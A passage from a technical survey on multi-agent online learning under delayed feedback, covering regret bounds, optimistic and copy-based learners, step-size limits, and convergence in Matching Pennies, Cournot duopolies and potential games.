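### Tests in simulation

The 2025 simulations used larger step sizes than the theorems allow, but their results still mostly matched the theorems. In the Matching Pennies runs with a delay of ten and a step size of 0.01, social regret settled at a small value when the weight was 11, 13 or 15. It stayed large when the weight was 3, 5, 7 or 9, as it did for ordinary optimistic learners.

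For $w = 11$, regret did not depend on the run length $T$ when the step size was fixed at 0.01, but it grew like $\sqrt{T}$ when the step size was $1/\sqrt{T}$. Smaller steps are therefore not always safer, because a learner that uses smaller steps in longer games loses the benefit of the forecast.

The second test used Sato's game, a version of Rock–Paper–Scissors known for complicated oscillations away from the equilibrium. Here, scissors beating paper counts double and one player gets a small bonus for draws, so the payoffs no longer add up to zero. The settings were otherwise those of the Matching Pennies test with the entropy regulariser. Regret was again small when the weight exceeded the delay and large when it did not. Because the game is not zero-sum, the convergence theorem does not apply, and the test measured only regret.

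Without the bonus for draws, the game is the weighted Rock–Paper–Scissors in which play converged at $w = 5$ and $w = 6$ with a delay of four. Convergence was faster at $w = 6$, an early sign that $w = m+1$ is not the best choice. The step size in these runs was about 28 times the theorem's limit for $w = 5$.

The remedy failed in one region. With a delay of 30, a weight of 35 and a step size of 0.01, social regret in Matching Pennies grew like $\sqrt{T}$, although the weight was well above the delay. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to accumulated forecast errors. The multiple $\lambda$ is 66 for a delay of ten but 496 for a delay of 30. Even at $w = m+1$, the regret theorem would require a step size of about 0.0005 for a delay of 30, a twentieth of the one in the simulation.

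The prediction fails partly because it follows a straight line while the players move along a spiral. At this step size, they turn by about 0.02 radians per round, or 11 degrees in ten rounds and 34 degrees in 30, so a straight line is a good forecast over ten rounds but a poor one over 30. The growth formula leaves out this curvature and wrongly predicts an inward spiral. In the exact solution of the unconstrained update equation, the distance from equilibrium doubles about every 230 rounds. The same equation gives convergence once the step size is below about 0.008, so the failure depends on both the delay and the step size.

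### Predicting beyond the next round

In February 2026, Fujimoto and colleagues derived how fast weighted optimistic learners converge in unconstrained bilinear games with an invertible payoff matrix $B$. They write $n = w - m$ for the number of rounds that the learner predicts beyond the present. They compared $w = m+1$, which predicts the next round, with $w = \tfrac{3}{2}m + 1$, which predicts about half a delay further.

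With next-round prediction, the distance from equilibrium after $t$ rounds is at most of order $\exp(-\Theta(t/m^5))$, where $\Theta$ hides constants that depend on the game. With extra prediction, the bound improves to $\exp(-\Theta(t/(m^2 \log m)))$. When the delay is long, doubling it multiplies the guaranteed convergence time by 32 in the first case and by a little over 4 in the second.

The proof starts from the ideal learner of the previous section, which updates on the payoffs of the coming round. This is the proximal-point method. The paper extends it to a learner that looks further ahead. Let $z$ contain both players' current strategies, $z'$ their next ones, and $Az$ the payoff vectors at $z$. The extended method solves

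$$z' = z + \eta A\,\big[z + (w - m)(z' - z)\big].$$

If $w - m = 1$, the bracket equals $z'$, which gives the ordinary proximal-point method. If $w - m$ is larger, the learner responds to a point beyond $z'$, on the line from $z$ through $z'$. In Matching Pennies, each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

$$\frac{1 + (w-m-1)^2 (2\eta)^2}{1 + (w-m)^2 (2\eta)^2}.$$

For small steps, the distance then shrinks by a fraction of about $(w - m - \tfrac{1}{2})(2\eta)^2$ per round, which agrees with the growth formula. Looking further ahead therefore speeds up convergence when the steps have to be small. Without delay, the ideal learner doesn't have to take small steps, and the advantage disappears. With very large steps, the ordinary proximal-point method reaches the equilibrium almost at once, while looking two rounds ahead can at best halve the distance each round.

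Real learners do not know $z'$, so they use the latest change in strategies they know about, which is $m+1$ rounds old, in place of the coming one. As in the Taylor expansion, the resulting error consists only of differences between one round's change and another's. The step size must be small enough for the inward pull to exceed this error.

With $w = m+1$, the pull is of order $\eta^2$ per round and the error is of order $m^2\eta^3$. To keep the error from exceeding the pull, $\eta$ can be at most of order $1/m^2$, which makes the pull at most of order $1/m^4$. The proof's bound is weaker by another factor of $m$ because it bounds the error by the largest distance over a number of past rounds that grows with the delay.

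With $w = \tfrac{3}{2}m+1$, the pull is of order $m\eta^2$. The proof substitutes the update rule into itself $j$ times, which leaves a leading error of order $(m\eta)^{2j+1}$. The pull can exceed this error if $\eta$ is at most of order $1/m^{2j/(2j-1)}$. As $j$ grows, this limit on $\eta$ approaches order $1/m$, and so does the pull at that limit. But each substitution brings in earlier rounds, so the number of past rounds involved grows in proportion to $jm$, and the guaranteed rate falls by the same factor. The best compromise is a $j$ of about $\log m$, which gives a rate of order $1/(m^2 \log m)$.

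To test the theorems, the researchers ran each combination of delay (2 to 80 rounds) and weight with 251 step sizes between about 0.0003 and 0.1 and kept the fastest. The table shows how the results depend on $m$, leaving out constants.

| | $w = m+1$ | $w = \tfrac{3}{2}m+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step size in the theorem | $1/m^2$ | about $1/m$ |
| Guaranteed convergence rate per round | $1/m^5$ | $1/(m^2 \log m)$ |
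| Best step size in the simulations | $1/m^{3/2}$ | $1/m$ |
| Convergence rate per round in the simulations | $1/m^3$ | $1/m$ |

In both Matching Pennies and ten games with random 5 × 5 payoff matrices, the simulated learners converged faster than the theorems guarantee, and extra prediction helped. The theorems don't formally cover Matching Pennies, because its matrix is not invertible.

For a delay of $m = 10$, the best step size in Matching Pennies was about 0.011 with a weight of $w = 11$ and 0.022 with $w = 16$. According to the update equation, the distance from equilibrium halves about every 5,000 rounds with the smaller weight and in fewer than 40 with the larger. So $w = m+1$ is enough to make play converge, but much too small if speed matters. Running $m+1$ separate copies of an undelayed learner would guarantee a rate of order $1/m$, but an agent would have to store all the copies.

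### Unknown delays and mixed opponents

All these guarantees assume that the delay is constant and known to the agents. For small steps, overestimating the delay is safer than underestimating it. An agent that expects a delay of 10 and uses a weight of 11 will spiral outward if the delay is actually 11, but converge faster than expected if it is 9.

For random delays, the 2025 paper suggests choosing a weight $w$ above the longest possible delay and always forecasting from the payoff that is $w - 1$ rounds old. Every forecast then starts from information of the same age, but that information is at least as old as the longest delay, even if such delays are rare. If most payoffs arrive after two rounds but a few take 20, those few raise $\lambda$ from 6 to 231. In 2026, Fujimoto and colleagues conjectured that agents need only a rough idea of how long delays are, but did not test this.

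The agents also need to know something about the game to set their step sizes. The step size in the regret theorem depends on the largest payoff, and the step sizes in the 2026 theorems depend on the whole matrix $B$. An independent learner may know neither. Full feedback also matters because the update multiplies the difference between two payoff vectors by $w$. If an agent had to estimate those vectors from the results of single actions, the update would multiply the estimation errors too.

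The theorems also assume that all agents use the same rule. Repeating the derivation of the growth formula for Matching Pennies players with different weights gives the same formula, with $w$ replaced by the average of the two weights. Suppose the delay is ten, player 1 uses a weight of 11, and player 2 is a plain learner with a weight of zero. The average is 5.5, so play spirals outward. Player 1 could stabilise the game alone, but only with a weight above 21 and correspondingly smaller steps.

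The opponent might also not be a learner of this kind. Flaspohler and colleagues prove that with the right step size, regret stays of order $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$, the best possible order, even if the forecasts are bad and the opponent is hostile. But that step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and with such steps two weighted optimistic learners had regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the Matching Pennies simulations. With the fixed step size that suits two such learners, the bound against a hostile opponent grows in proportion to $T$. An agent would therefore have to know in advance which kind of opponent it faces to choose its step size.

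In November 2026, Esposito and colleagues removed both this dilemma and the need to know the delay with a different method. Their learner uses each payoff vector as a forecast at most once, instead of counting the latest one many times. It also pulls its new strategy towards several earlier ones, including those it used in the rounds whose payoffs have just arrived. Ordinary optimistic learning lacks this pull under delay. The learner sets the strength of the pull from the delays and forecast errors it has seen so far, so it does not need to know in advance how its opponent will behave.

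The guarantees cover regret and average play, but not convergence of the strategies the players use in each round. The fast rates also require both players to receive a round's payoffs at the same time. If their delays differ, they are no longer independent learners, because they have to tell each other which payoffs have arrived and wait to use a round's payoffs until both have received them.

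## How much regret must a delay cost?

With a delay of $m$ rounds, weighted optimistic learners have a social regret of order $m^2$. The delay makes some of this regret unavoidable, but a better method could remove the rest. To find the unavoidable part, we start with a single learner that can assume nothing about its payoffs, which may come from other learners, from chance, or from an opponent who knows its algorithm.

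### One learner and arbitrary payoffs

Without delay, the best guarantee against arbitrary payoffs is a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. A simple way to handle a delay of $m$ rounds is to run $m+1$ copies of an ordinary learner in rotation. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit this idea to a 2002 paper by Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich. If $m = 3$, the first copy plays rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second plays rounds 2, 6, 10 and so on. The payoffs of round 1 arrive at the end of round 4, before the first copy plays again in round 5. Each copy therefore learns without delay, but plays only a quarter of the rounds.

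If an undelayed learner has regret of at most $c\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rounds, each copy has regret of at most $c\sqrt{T/(m+1)}$. The agent's regret is at most the sum over its copies, because no single strategy can earn more than the best strategy for each copy's own rounds. This gives

$$(m+1)\cdot c\sqrt{\frac{T}{m+1}} = c\sqrt{(m+1)\,T}.$$

A delay of three rounds doubles the bound. The average regret per round, $c\sqrt{(m+1)/T}$, depends only on $T/(m+1)$, so a delay of $m$ makes learning take $m+1$ times as long.

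No method can improve on this order in the worst case. Suppose player 2 in Matching Pennies tosses a coin, shows the result for $m+1$ rounds, and then tosses again. Player 1 first learns the result of each toss at the end of the last round that uses it, so its expected earnings are zero. But after 10,000 rounds one side has usually come up more often, and always showing that side would have earned player 1 about 80 points without delay and 160 with $m = 3$. The total is larger with the delay because, although there are a quarter as many tosses, each is worth four times as many points.

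This argument doesn't apply when payoffs only vary randomly around fixed averages. Joulani and colleagues show that delay then adds a fixed amount to regret instead of multiplying it.

### Delays that vary

Joulani and colleagues extend the method to varying delays. In each round, the agent uses any copy that is not waiting for a payoff, and creates a new one if all of them are. The number of copies is one more than the largest number of payoffs outstanding at any time. That largest number can be far smaller than the longest delay. If delays are random and independent with a mean of ten rounds, their bound on its expected value over 10,000 rounds is about 49.

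An agent can also manage with one learner that uses each payoff as it arrives. Let $D(T)$ be the total delay, the sum of the delays of all $T$ rounds. If payoff vectors have a length of at most 1, the regret bound that Hsieh and colleagues derive for such a regularised-leader learner becomes

$$\frac{h_{\max}}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\big(T + 2D(T)\big).$$

The first term is the regret from moving slowly, and $\eta T/2$ is the regret from moving fast, which is present even without delay. The rest comes from missing payoff vectors. Each one shifts the strategy by at most $\eta$ from where it would otherwise be, and $D(T)$ counts the missing vectors over all rounds. The best step size is $\sqrt{2h_{\max}/(T + 2D(T))}$, which gives regret at most $\sqrt{2h_{\max}(T + 2D(T))}$. For a constant delay, $D(T)$ is about $mT$, so the bound has the same order as with copies.

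The two methods differ more when delays are uneven. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, the payoffs of 100 consecutive rounds arrive 1,000 rounds late and all others arrive on time. The agent then needs 101 copies, and the simple bound for copies is about 1,000, ignoring constants. The total delay is 100,000, so the bound for a single learner is about 330. Esposito and colleagues narrow this gap by always using the free copy the agent created first, but they also prove that no way of assigning rounds to copies can close it for every sequence of delays. The remaining gap is a factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of copies.

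Sometimes it is better to ignore late payoffs. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives a method for choosing which payoffs to skip. Each skipped round adds at most a constant to the regret bound, but its delay no longer counts towards the total. In the example, skipping the 100 late payoffs lowers the delay's part of the bound from about 316 to 100. The method can be used without knowing the delays or the number of rounds in advance.

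Hsieh and colleagues study agents that cooperate to lower a single total regret but have no common clock, which makes the step size harder to choose. Each agent counts the payoff reports it has used. If at most $m$ reports can be missing, the current round number is at most this count plus $m+1$, and this bound is accurate enough to set the step size. The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$ for long runs, under a mild condition on the order in which agents use reports. Other versions of the method adjust the step size to the delays and payoffs the agents have observed.

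### When the agent sees only its own payoff

Copies are a poor choice under bandit feedback, where the agent learns only the payoff of the action it chose, because each copy must try every action without using the other copies' results. With $K$ actions, the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{(m+1)KT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

A single learner can do better. Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays*, analyse EXP3, a form of multiplicative weights that estimates the whole payoff vector from the one payoff it sees. They prove a regret of order

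$$\sqrt{\big(KT + D(T)\big)\log K}.$$

The number of actions and the delay are now added instead of multiplied. With ten actions, a delay of ten rounds raises this bound by about 40%, but would more than triple the bound under full feedback. Bistritz and colleagues explain that a bandit learner has less information to lose from a delay. They credit the best possible order, $\sqrt{KT + D(T)\log K}$, to Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin.

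For continuous actions, Ryabchenko and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{D(T)} + T^{3/4}\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions. In a game of 10,000 rounds, delay starts to dominate this bound when it averages about 100 rounds, compared with about ten in the earlier bound of Bistritz and colleagues. Both bounds hold for arbitrary payoffs. The faster rates for learners that play each other assume full feedback.

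### Two optimistic learners

If two optimistic learners in a zero-sum game both run $m+1$ copies, each pair of copies has regret below the fixed limit for undelayed play, so the total regret is at most $m+1$ times that limit. Zhuang and colleagues prove that both individual and social regret are then of order $m+1$, up to logarithmic factors. For a delay of $m=10$ rounds, the guarantee is 11 times as large as without delay, compared with 66 times for weighted optimistic learning.

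They also prove that no learning method can improve on order $m+1$ in general, because for every method some payoff table gives each player at least that much regret. A simple game shows why. Each player has a good action and a bad one, and choosing the bad one gives the other player a point. The players don't know which action is which, and they get no feedback for the first $m+1$ rounds. On average over these rounds, each player must give one of its actions a probability of at least one half. If that is the bad action, the player's regret is at least $(m+1)/2$. The player cannot make up for this later, because no action beats the good one in any round.

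Zhuang and colleagues' results for players using the same method assume a fixed delay that both players know. Esposito and colleagues give a single algorithm that achieves the best order of regret without this knowledge. Its regret is of the order of the largest number of outstanding payoffs plus one against a player with the same method and the same delays, and of order $\sqrt{T + D(T)}$ against any other opponent.

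Running copies of a learner should also work beyond zero-sum games. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an optimistic method that, without delay, keeps every agent's regret below a limit that does not depend on $T$, in games with any finite number of players and actions. If all agents run $m+1$ copies of this method, each agent's regret is at most $m+1$ times that limit. For the same games, Fujimoto and colleagues' regret bound for a single weighted optimistic learner grows like $T^{1/4}$.

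### Splitting one delayed game into several undelayed ones

If two players have the same delay and rotate their copies at the same pace, each copy always plays against the same copy of the other player, and its payoffs depend on no other copy. The delayed game is therefore $m+1$ separate games without delay, played in turn. Esposito and colleagues use this to bound regret, but it also applies to the strategies. If learners without delay come within a given distance of equilibrium after $n$ rounds and stay there, the copies do the same after $(m+1)n$ rounds.

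Last-iterate convergence therefore still holds under the delay. The copies could use, for example, the method based on optimistic multiplicative weights for which Tsuchiya proves a last-iterate rate. In unconstrained Matching Pennies, the update equation implies that undelayed optimistic learners with a step size of 0.25 halve their distance from equilibrium about every two rounds. With a delay of ten, halving the distance takes about 22 rounds with copies, compared with just under 40 for weighted optimistic learners with a weight of 16.

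In games with several equilibria, different copies may approach different ones, so play can keep changing from round to round even after every copy has settled. This cannot happen if all copies start with the same strategy and receive exact payoff vectors, because they then make identical updates and the agent plays each strategy $m+1$ times in a row. Two such agents could do the same without copies if each held its strategy for $m+1$ rounds and then updated on the payoffs from the first. But a hostile opponent could exploit this by playing differently in the other $m$ rounds, whose payoffs the agent ignores.

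The game also has to start afresh every round. If one round changes the state of the next, each copy's actions affect the other copies, so the game does not split.

Unequal delays break the pairing. Suppose that player 1 has a delay of one round and runs copies A and B, while player 2 has a delay of two rounds and runs copies C, D and E:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
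| Player 1's copy | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Player 2's copy | C | D | E | C | D | E | C |

Copy A meets C, then E, then D, and only returns to C in round 7. It forecasts that its next payoffs will resemble its latest ones, but those came from a different copy of player 2. Similarly, each of player 2's copies alternates between A and B. If A leans slightly more towards heads than B, copy C sees player 1's lean rise and fall from turn to turn, and wrongly predicts that each change will continue.

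In Matching Pennies without constraints, these errors prevent convergence. Solving the update equations for small step sizes shows that the difference between A and B grows by a fraction of about $3\eta^2$ per round. With $\eta = 0.01$, it doubles about every 2,300 rounds. The average of the two copies moves towards equilibrium at first, so play can appear to settle before the difference dominates.

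The players can restore the pairing if both use the longer delay. Player 1 would then run three copies and wait an extra round before using its payoffs. If the delays are constant, the players need to agree on this only once. If the delays vary, they must keep communicating and also choose between free copies by the same rule, or the pairs will separate even when both players have the same delays.

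### What low regret implies about equilibrium

Regret guarantees against arbitrary opponents still hold when players have different delays and use different algorithms. However, the players lose any guarantee about the strategies they use in a particular round.

When every agent has low regret, the record of joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, one for each agent, from which no agent would gain by committing to a single action in advance while the others keep to the distribution. If we draw a past round at random, an agent's expected gain from such a commitment is its regret divided by $T$. With a delay of $m$, the possible gain shrinks like $\sqrt{(m+1)/T}$ under the guarantee for arbitrary payoffs, and like $(m+1)/T$ if all agents run matching copies of a method with constant regret.

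A coarse correlated equilibrium can describe agents who never settle. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads every day, and each gets one point for having a road to itself. They start on different roads and swap every day, so each earns a point a day. Always taking the same road would have earned half as much, so neither has any regret. To describe this equilibrium, we have to record which roads the two drivers took on the same day. Averaging each driver's choices separately would instead describe two drivers who choose independently at random and meet half the time.

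In two-player zero-sum games, averaging each player's strategies separately over time is enough to approach a Nash equilibrium. Bistritz and colleagues note that this also holds for zero-sum polymatrix games with finitely many actions.

Bistritz and colleagues also show that averages can converge when delays are too long for any learner to guarantee low regret. If the delay in round $t$ is about $t$ rounds, a hostile opponent can make any learner's regret grow in proportion to $T$. But when all players use EXP3 with a step size that shrinks over time, the average of their play, weighted by each round's step size, still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in expectation. In zero-sum games, the players' weighted average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The players may have different delays, and the delays may grow slightly faster than $t$. However, the guaranteed convergence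 is extremely slow. For delays of about $t$, the bound on the distance from the set shrinks like $1/\log\log T$, and $\log\log T$ is only about 3 after a billion rounds.

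## In which games do learners settle despite delay?

In Matching Pennies, the players' incentives make them circle the equilibrium rather than move towards it, so one round of delay is enough to make ordinary optimistic learners spiral outward. In many other games, an agent that strays from equilibrium has its own incentive to return. A firm that produces too much, for example, lowers the price of everything it sells, so it gains by cutting back. This incentive can outweigh the effect of delay if the agents take small enough steps.

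### Pull and rotation

Suppose two players are at distances $a$ and $b$ from their equilibrium strategies, and the slopes of their payoffs are $-\kappa a + \rho b$ and $-\kappa b - \rho a$. The number $\kappa$ measures how strongly the game pulls each player back, and $\rho$ how strongly it makes them circle. Matching Pennies has $\kappa = 0$ and $\rho = 2$. If both players use the plain gradient rule with slopes that are $m$ rounds old, the approximation used earlier for Matching Pennies gives

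$$\log |z^{t+1}| - \log |z^t| \approx -\kappa\eta + \big(m + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)(\rho^2 - \kappa^2)\,\eta^2 ,$$

where $|z|$ is again the distance from equilibrium. The pull is proportional to $\eta$, but the outward push from delay is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the step size therefore halves the pull and quarters the push. If $\kappa$ is positive, play spirals inward at every small enough step size, however long the delay. If $\kappa$ is zero, only the push remains, and smaller steps just slow it down.

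Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the exact limit on the step size. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the direction in which the slopes push the players and the straight line to equilibrium, so that $\tan\theta = \rho/\kappa$. Let $c = \eta\sqrt{\kappa^2+\rho^2}$ be the length of a step as a fraction of the reported distance from equilibrium. Play converges if and only if

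$$0 < c < 2\cos\frac{m\pi + \theta}{2m+1}.$$

The table shows this upper limit on $c$ for several angles and delays.

| Angle $\theta$ | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (pull only) | 2 | 1 | 0.149 |
| 45° | 1.414 | 0.518 | 0.075 |
| 80° | 0.347 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
| 90° (rotation only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the pull toward equilibrium is weak, only a narrow range of step sizes lets learners settle, and a delay of ten rounds shrinks that range by a factor of 13 to 21. Some step size still works unless the learning dynamics are purely rotational.

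### A Cournot duopoly

The two firms in the earlier example of late gradients form a Cournot duopoly, in which each firm $i$ chooses its output $q_i$ and the price falls as total output rises. With a price of $1 - q_1 - q_2$ and no costs, the slope of firm 1's profit with respect to its own output is $1 - 2q_1 - q_2$. Both firms' slopes are zero at the Nash equilibrium, $q_1 = q_2 = 1/3$. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the firms' deviations from these outputs, firm 1's slope is $-2e_1 - e_2$.

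Suppose first that the whole gradient is $m$ rounds old, as it is when profits arrive late. Then

$$e_1^{t+1} = e_1^t - \eta\,\big(2e_1^{t-m} + e_2^{t-m}\big), \qquad e_2^{t+1} = e_2^t - \eta\,\big(2e_2^{t-m} + e_1^{t-m}\big).$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them. The total deviation $S = e_1 + e_2$ and the difference $D = e_1 - e_2$ follow

$$S^{t+1} = S^t - 3\eta\, S^{t-m}, \qquad D^{t+1} = D^t - \eta\, D^{t-m}.$$

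There is no rotation here, so we can use the criterion with $\theta = 0$. Matsunaga credits this case to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The total sets the stricter condition:

$$3\eta < 2\cos\frac{m\pi}{2m+1}.$$

The step size must be below 0.667 without delay, 0.333 with a delay of one round, and 0.050 with a delay of ten.

Above the limit, the firms overcorrect. Suppose both have been producing 0.05 too much for a long time, and the delay is ten rounds. When they start to cut back, their reports still show the old surplus for ten more rounds. With $\eta = 0.04$, total output falls from 0.1 above equilibrium to 0.076 below it before rising again, and later swings die out. With $\eta = 0.1$, total output falls to 0.27 below equilibrium, and the swings grow until output reaches zero.

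Now suppose that each firm knows the demand curve and its own current output, and only its snapshot of the rival's output is old. Firm 1 then follows

$$e_1^{t+1} = (1 - 2\eta)\,e_1^t - \eta\, e_2^{t-m},$$

and firm 2 does the same with the roles reversed. Any step size up to 1/2 now converges, for every fixed $m$. To prove this, let $M$ be the largest deviation of either firm, ignoring signs, in rounds $t-m$ to $t$. Since $1 - 2\eta$ is not negative,

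$$|e_1^{t+1}| \le (1-2\eta)M + \eta M = (1-\eta)M .$$

The same holds for firm 2. No new deviation exceeds $M$, so the bound also applies to the rounds that follow. After $m+1$ rounds, all the deviations that went into $M$ have dropped out of the window, and the largest remaining deviation is at most $(1-\eta)M$. Every further $m+1$ rounds shrink this bound by the same factor, so both firms' deviations approach zero.

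For step sizes between 1/2 and 2/3, the factor is $3\eta - 1$ instead of $1-\eta$, but it is still below 1. The limit on the step size is therefore 2/3 at any delay, the same as with no delay. The proof also holds when the two firms have different delays and those delays vary, as long as none exceeds $m$.

Old information about the rival still slows convergence. With $\eta = 0.1$, solving the equations shows that the slowest part of the deviation halves about every 7 rounds without delay and about every 16 with a delay of ten rounds. If the firms' information about their own output were equally old, the same step size would make them diverge. Russell, Rickard and Howroyd (1986), in *The Effects of Delays on the Stability and Rate of Convergence*, also found that information delays in discrete-time oligopoly models did not affect stability but could slow convergence.

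### When own effects outweigh the others'

The contraction proof works because a firm's own output affects its slope twice as much as its rival's output does. Tang and Cheng (2005), in *Delay Dependent Stability Criterion for Time Discrete Linear Systems*, prove a more general result in which each effect can have a different delay. One of their examples is an arms race, where each country adjusts its military spending to its own past spending and its rival's. If own effects outweigh cross effects by a sufficient margin, the delays in the cross effects can have any length, and only the delays in the own effects limit how large the own effects can be. In the duopoly, if firms learn their own output ten rounds late, this result guarantees convergence for step sizes below about 0.031, however old their information about each other is.

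For games that need not be linear, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games*, call the corresponding condition quasi-dominance. Let $\mu_i$ be the lowest rate at which agent $i$'s slope falls as it raises its own action, and $L_{ij}$ the largest rate at which agent $j$'s action can change that slope. The game is quasi-dominant if there are positive weights $r_1, \dots, r_N$ such that, for every agent,

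$$r_i\,\mu_i > \sum_{j \ne i} r_j L_{ij} .$$

The duopoly meets this condition with equal weights, since $2 > 1$. The contraction proof extends to any number of agents with quadratic payoffs if we divide each agent's deviation by its weight. For small enough steps, the largest weighted deviation then shrinks by a fraction of at least

$$\eta\,\min_i \Big(\mu_i - \frac{1}{r_i}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j L_{ij}\Big)$$

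every $m+1$ rounds.

Wang and colleagues apply the condition to agents that update at different times, each at least once in any $B$ rounds. If the agents have exact slopes, the squared distance from equilibrium after $T$ rounds is at most of order $B^3 \ln(T/B)/T$. If they see only their own costs, the bound on its expected value is of order $B^2 \ln(T/B)/T^{1/3}$. In a simulated market of three firms that met the condition, play converged when the firms updated every 7, 5 and 3 rounds, and more slowly when they updated every 17, 13 and 7. In a second market that did not meet the condition, play converged when all three firms updated together, but diverged at every step size when firm 1 updated every round and the others every second round.

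Quasi-dominance is harder to satisfy with more agents. With four Cournot firms and a price of one minus total output, a firm's own effect is still 2, but its three rivals have a combined effect of 3, so the condition fails. Old information about rivals then does limit the step size. According to the update equations, gradient learners converge for any step size below 0.4 without delay, but only below about 0.088 when rivals' outputs are ten rounds old. Small steps still work because the firms' gradients still move them towards equilibrium.

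Matrix games cannot satisfy the condition, because an agent's own strategy does not affect its payoff vector and every $\mu_i$ is therefore zero. For gradient learners, this also means that an equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability cannot attract play from every direction. Either it attracts play along some directions and repels it along others, or play only rotates. An equilibrium where each agent has a single best action is less vulnerable to delay, because once play is close to it, the same actions are best under both old and current payoffs.

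### Delays that keep growing

With a fixed step size, the duopoly's limit depends on the longest delay. If the step size shrinks over time, delays can even grow without bound. Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Feedback Delays in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove this for games with a property they call variational stability. Let $v_i(x)$ be the slope of agent $i$'s payoff in its own action when the agents play $x$. An equilibrium $x^*$ is variationally stable if, for some positive weights $\lambda_i$,

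$$\sum_i \lambda_i \big\langle v_i(x),\, x_i - x_i^* \big\rangle \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x,$$

with equality only at $x^*$ itself. In other words, the weighted slopes always point at least partly towards equilibrium. In the Cournot duopoly with equal weights, the sum is $-(e_1^2 + e_2^2 + (e_1+e_2)^2)$, which is negative everywhere except at equilibrium. In Matching Pennies it is $2ab - 2ab = 0$ everywhere, so the condition fails.

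Monotone games, a better-known class, satisfy a similar inequality between any two points, so their equilibria are variationally stable. Wang and colleagues argue that monotonicity is not enough for agents that update at different times, but the diverging market they give as an example is not monotone in this sense. If its first two firms raise output together, both slopes push them further from equilibrium, so no positive weights can make the sum negative.

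The first result of Zhou and colleagues covers regularised-leader learners whose delays are bounded and the same for all players. Their step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with $1/t$. Each round, players add up the slopes that arrive, in any order, and don't need to know which rounds they came from. Their strategies then converge to the equilibrium. Over the length of a delay, a strategy moves by at most about $m\eta$, so as the step size $\eta$ shrinks, old slopes get closer to the current ones, while the pull per unit of step size stays the same.

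If delays differ between players, one may receive two reports and take a double step in a round when another receives nothing and doesn't move. A modified method called delayed mirror descent has each player average the slopes that arrive together and reuse the latest batch when nothing arrives, so every player takes one step per round. It converges even if delays differ and grow, provided that the step sizes taken since the oldest slope in use add up to an amount that approaches zero. This condition limits how far the players could have moved since then, not how many rounds have passed.

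The delay in round $t$ can therefore be of order $t \log t$, which is nearly 7,000 rounds by round 1,000. For such delays, Zhou and colleagues use a step size of $1/(t \log t \log\log t)$. These steps add up to infinity, as they must for the players to reach an equilibrium from any starting point, but their running total grows only like $\log\log\log t$, which is about 1.1 after a billion rounds. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but with these steps convergence would have to be extremely slow.

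Héliou and colleagues allow less delay but require less feedback, since each player sees only its own payoff. In monotone games, their method converges to the unique equilibrium with probability 1 if delays grow more slowly than $t^\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$. Players keep late payoffs in a queue and use at most one per round, oldest first, so they never respond to a whole batch of old, noisy estimates at once.

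Both the step size and the size of the random perturbations must shrink, in proportion to $1/t^c$ and $1/t^b$ respectively. The theorem sets three conditions:

$$2c - b > 1 + \alpha, \qquad b + c > 1, \qquad 2c - 2b > 1 .$$

The first condition limits the error from outdated information. The second limits the bias from measuring payoffs at perturbed actions instead of the intended ones, and the third limits the noise in the estimated slopes. For example, $c = 1$ and $b = 1/4$ satisfy all three when delays grow more slowly than $\sqrt{t}$. Delay appears only in the first condition, which also involves $b$ because smaller perturbations make the estimated slopes noisier, so players move further before feedback arrives.

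The method also guarantees each player regret of order $T^{3/4} + T^{(2+\alpha)/3}$ against arbitrary payoffs, up to logarithmic factors. If delays grow more slowly than $t^{1/4}$, the first term is larger, so delay does not change the order of regret.

Potential games tolerate the fastest growth in delays. In such a game, a single function $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as an agent's cost whenever that agent alone changes its action. Agents that lower their own costs are therefore all descending $\Phi$, and gradient play has no rotation. The Cournot duopoly is an example, with $\Phi = q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_1q_2 - q_1 - q_2$.

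Huang and Hu (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of A Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm*, study potential games in which $\Phi$ is convex and smooth, with an accelerated form of gradient descent. Each player updates on the most recent slope it has, as often as necessary, and ignores older ones that arrive later. Delays may differ between players, but the players must agree on their step sizes. If the delay in round $t$ is at most of order $t^\alpha$, the gap between $\Phi$ and its minimum shrinks at these rates:

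| Growth of delays | Bound on the gap after $t$ rounds | Value at $t = 10^9$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| None (no delay) | $1/t^2$ | $10^{-18}$ |
| Bounded ($\alpha = 0$) | $1/t$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| $\alpha = 1/2$ | $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.00003 |
| Linear ($\alpha = 1$) | $\log\log t / \log t$ | 0.15 |
| Faster than linear ($\alpha > 1$) | $\log\log\log t / \log\log t$ | 0.37 |

Even a bounded delay removes the guaranteed benefit of acceleration. Play still converges in theory when delays grow like $t^2$, where the slope from round 100 may arrive only after round 10,000. The bounds apply to a running average that each player keeps, but the players' actions get closer to this average over time, so they approach the minimum too.

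### Adding a pull through regularisation

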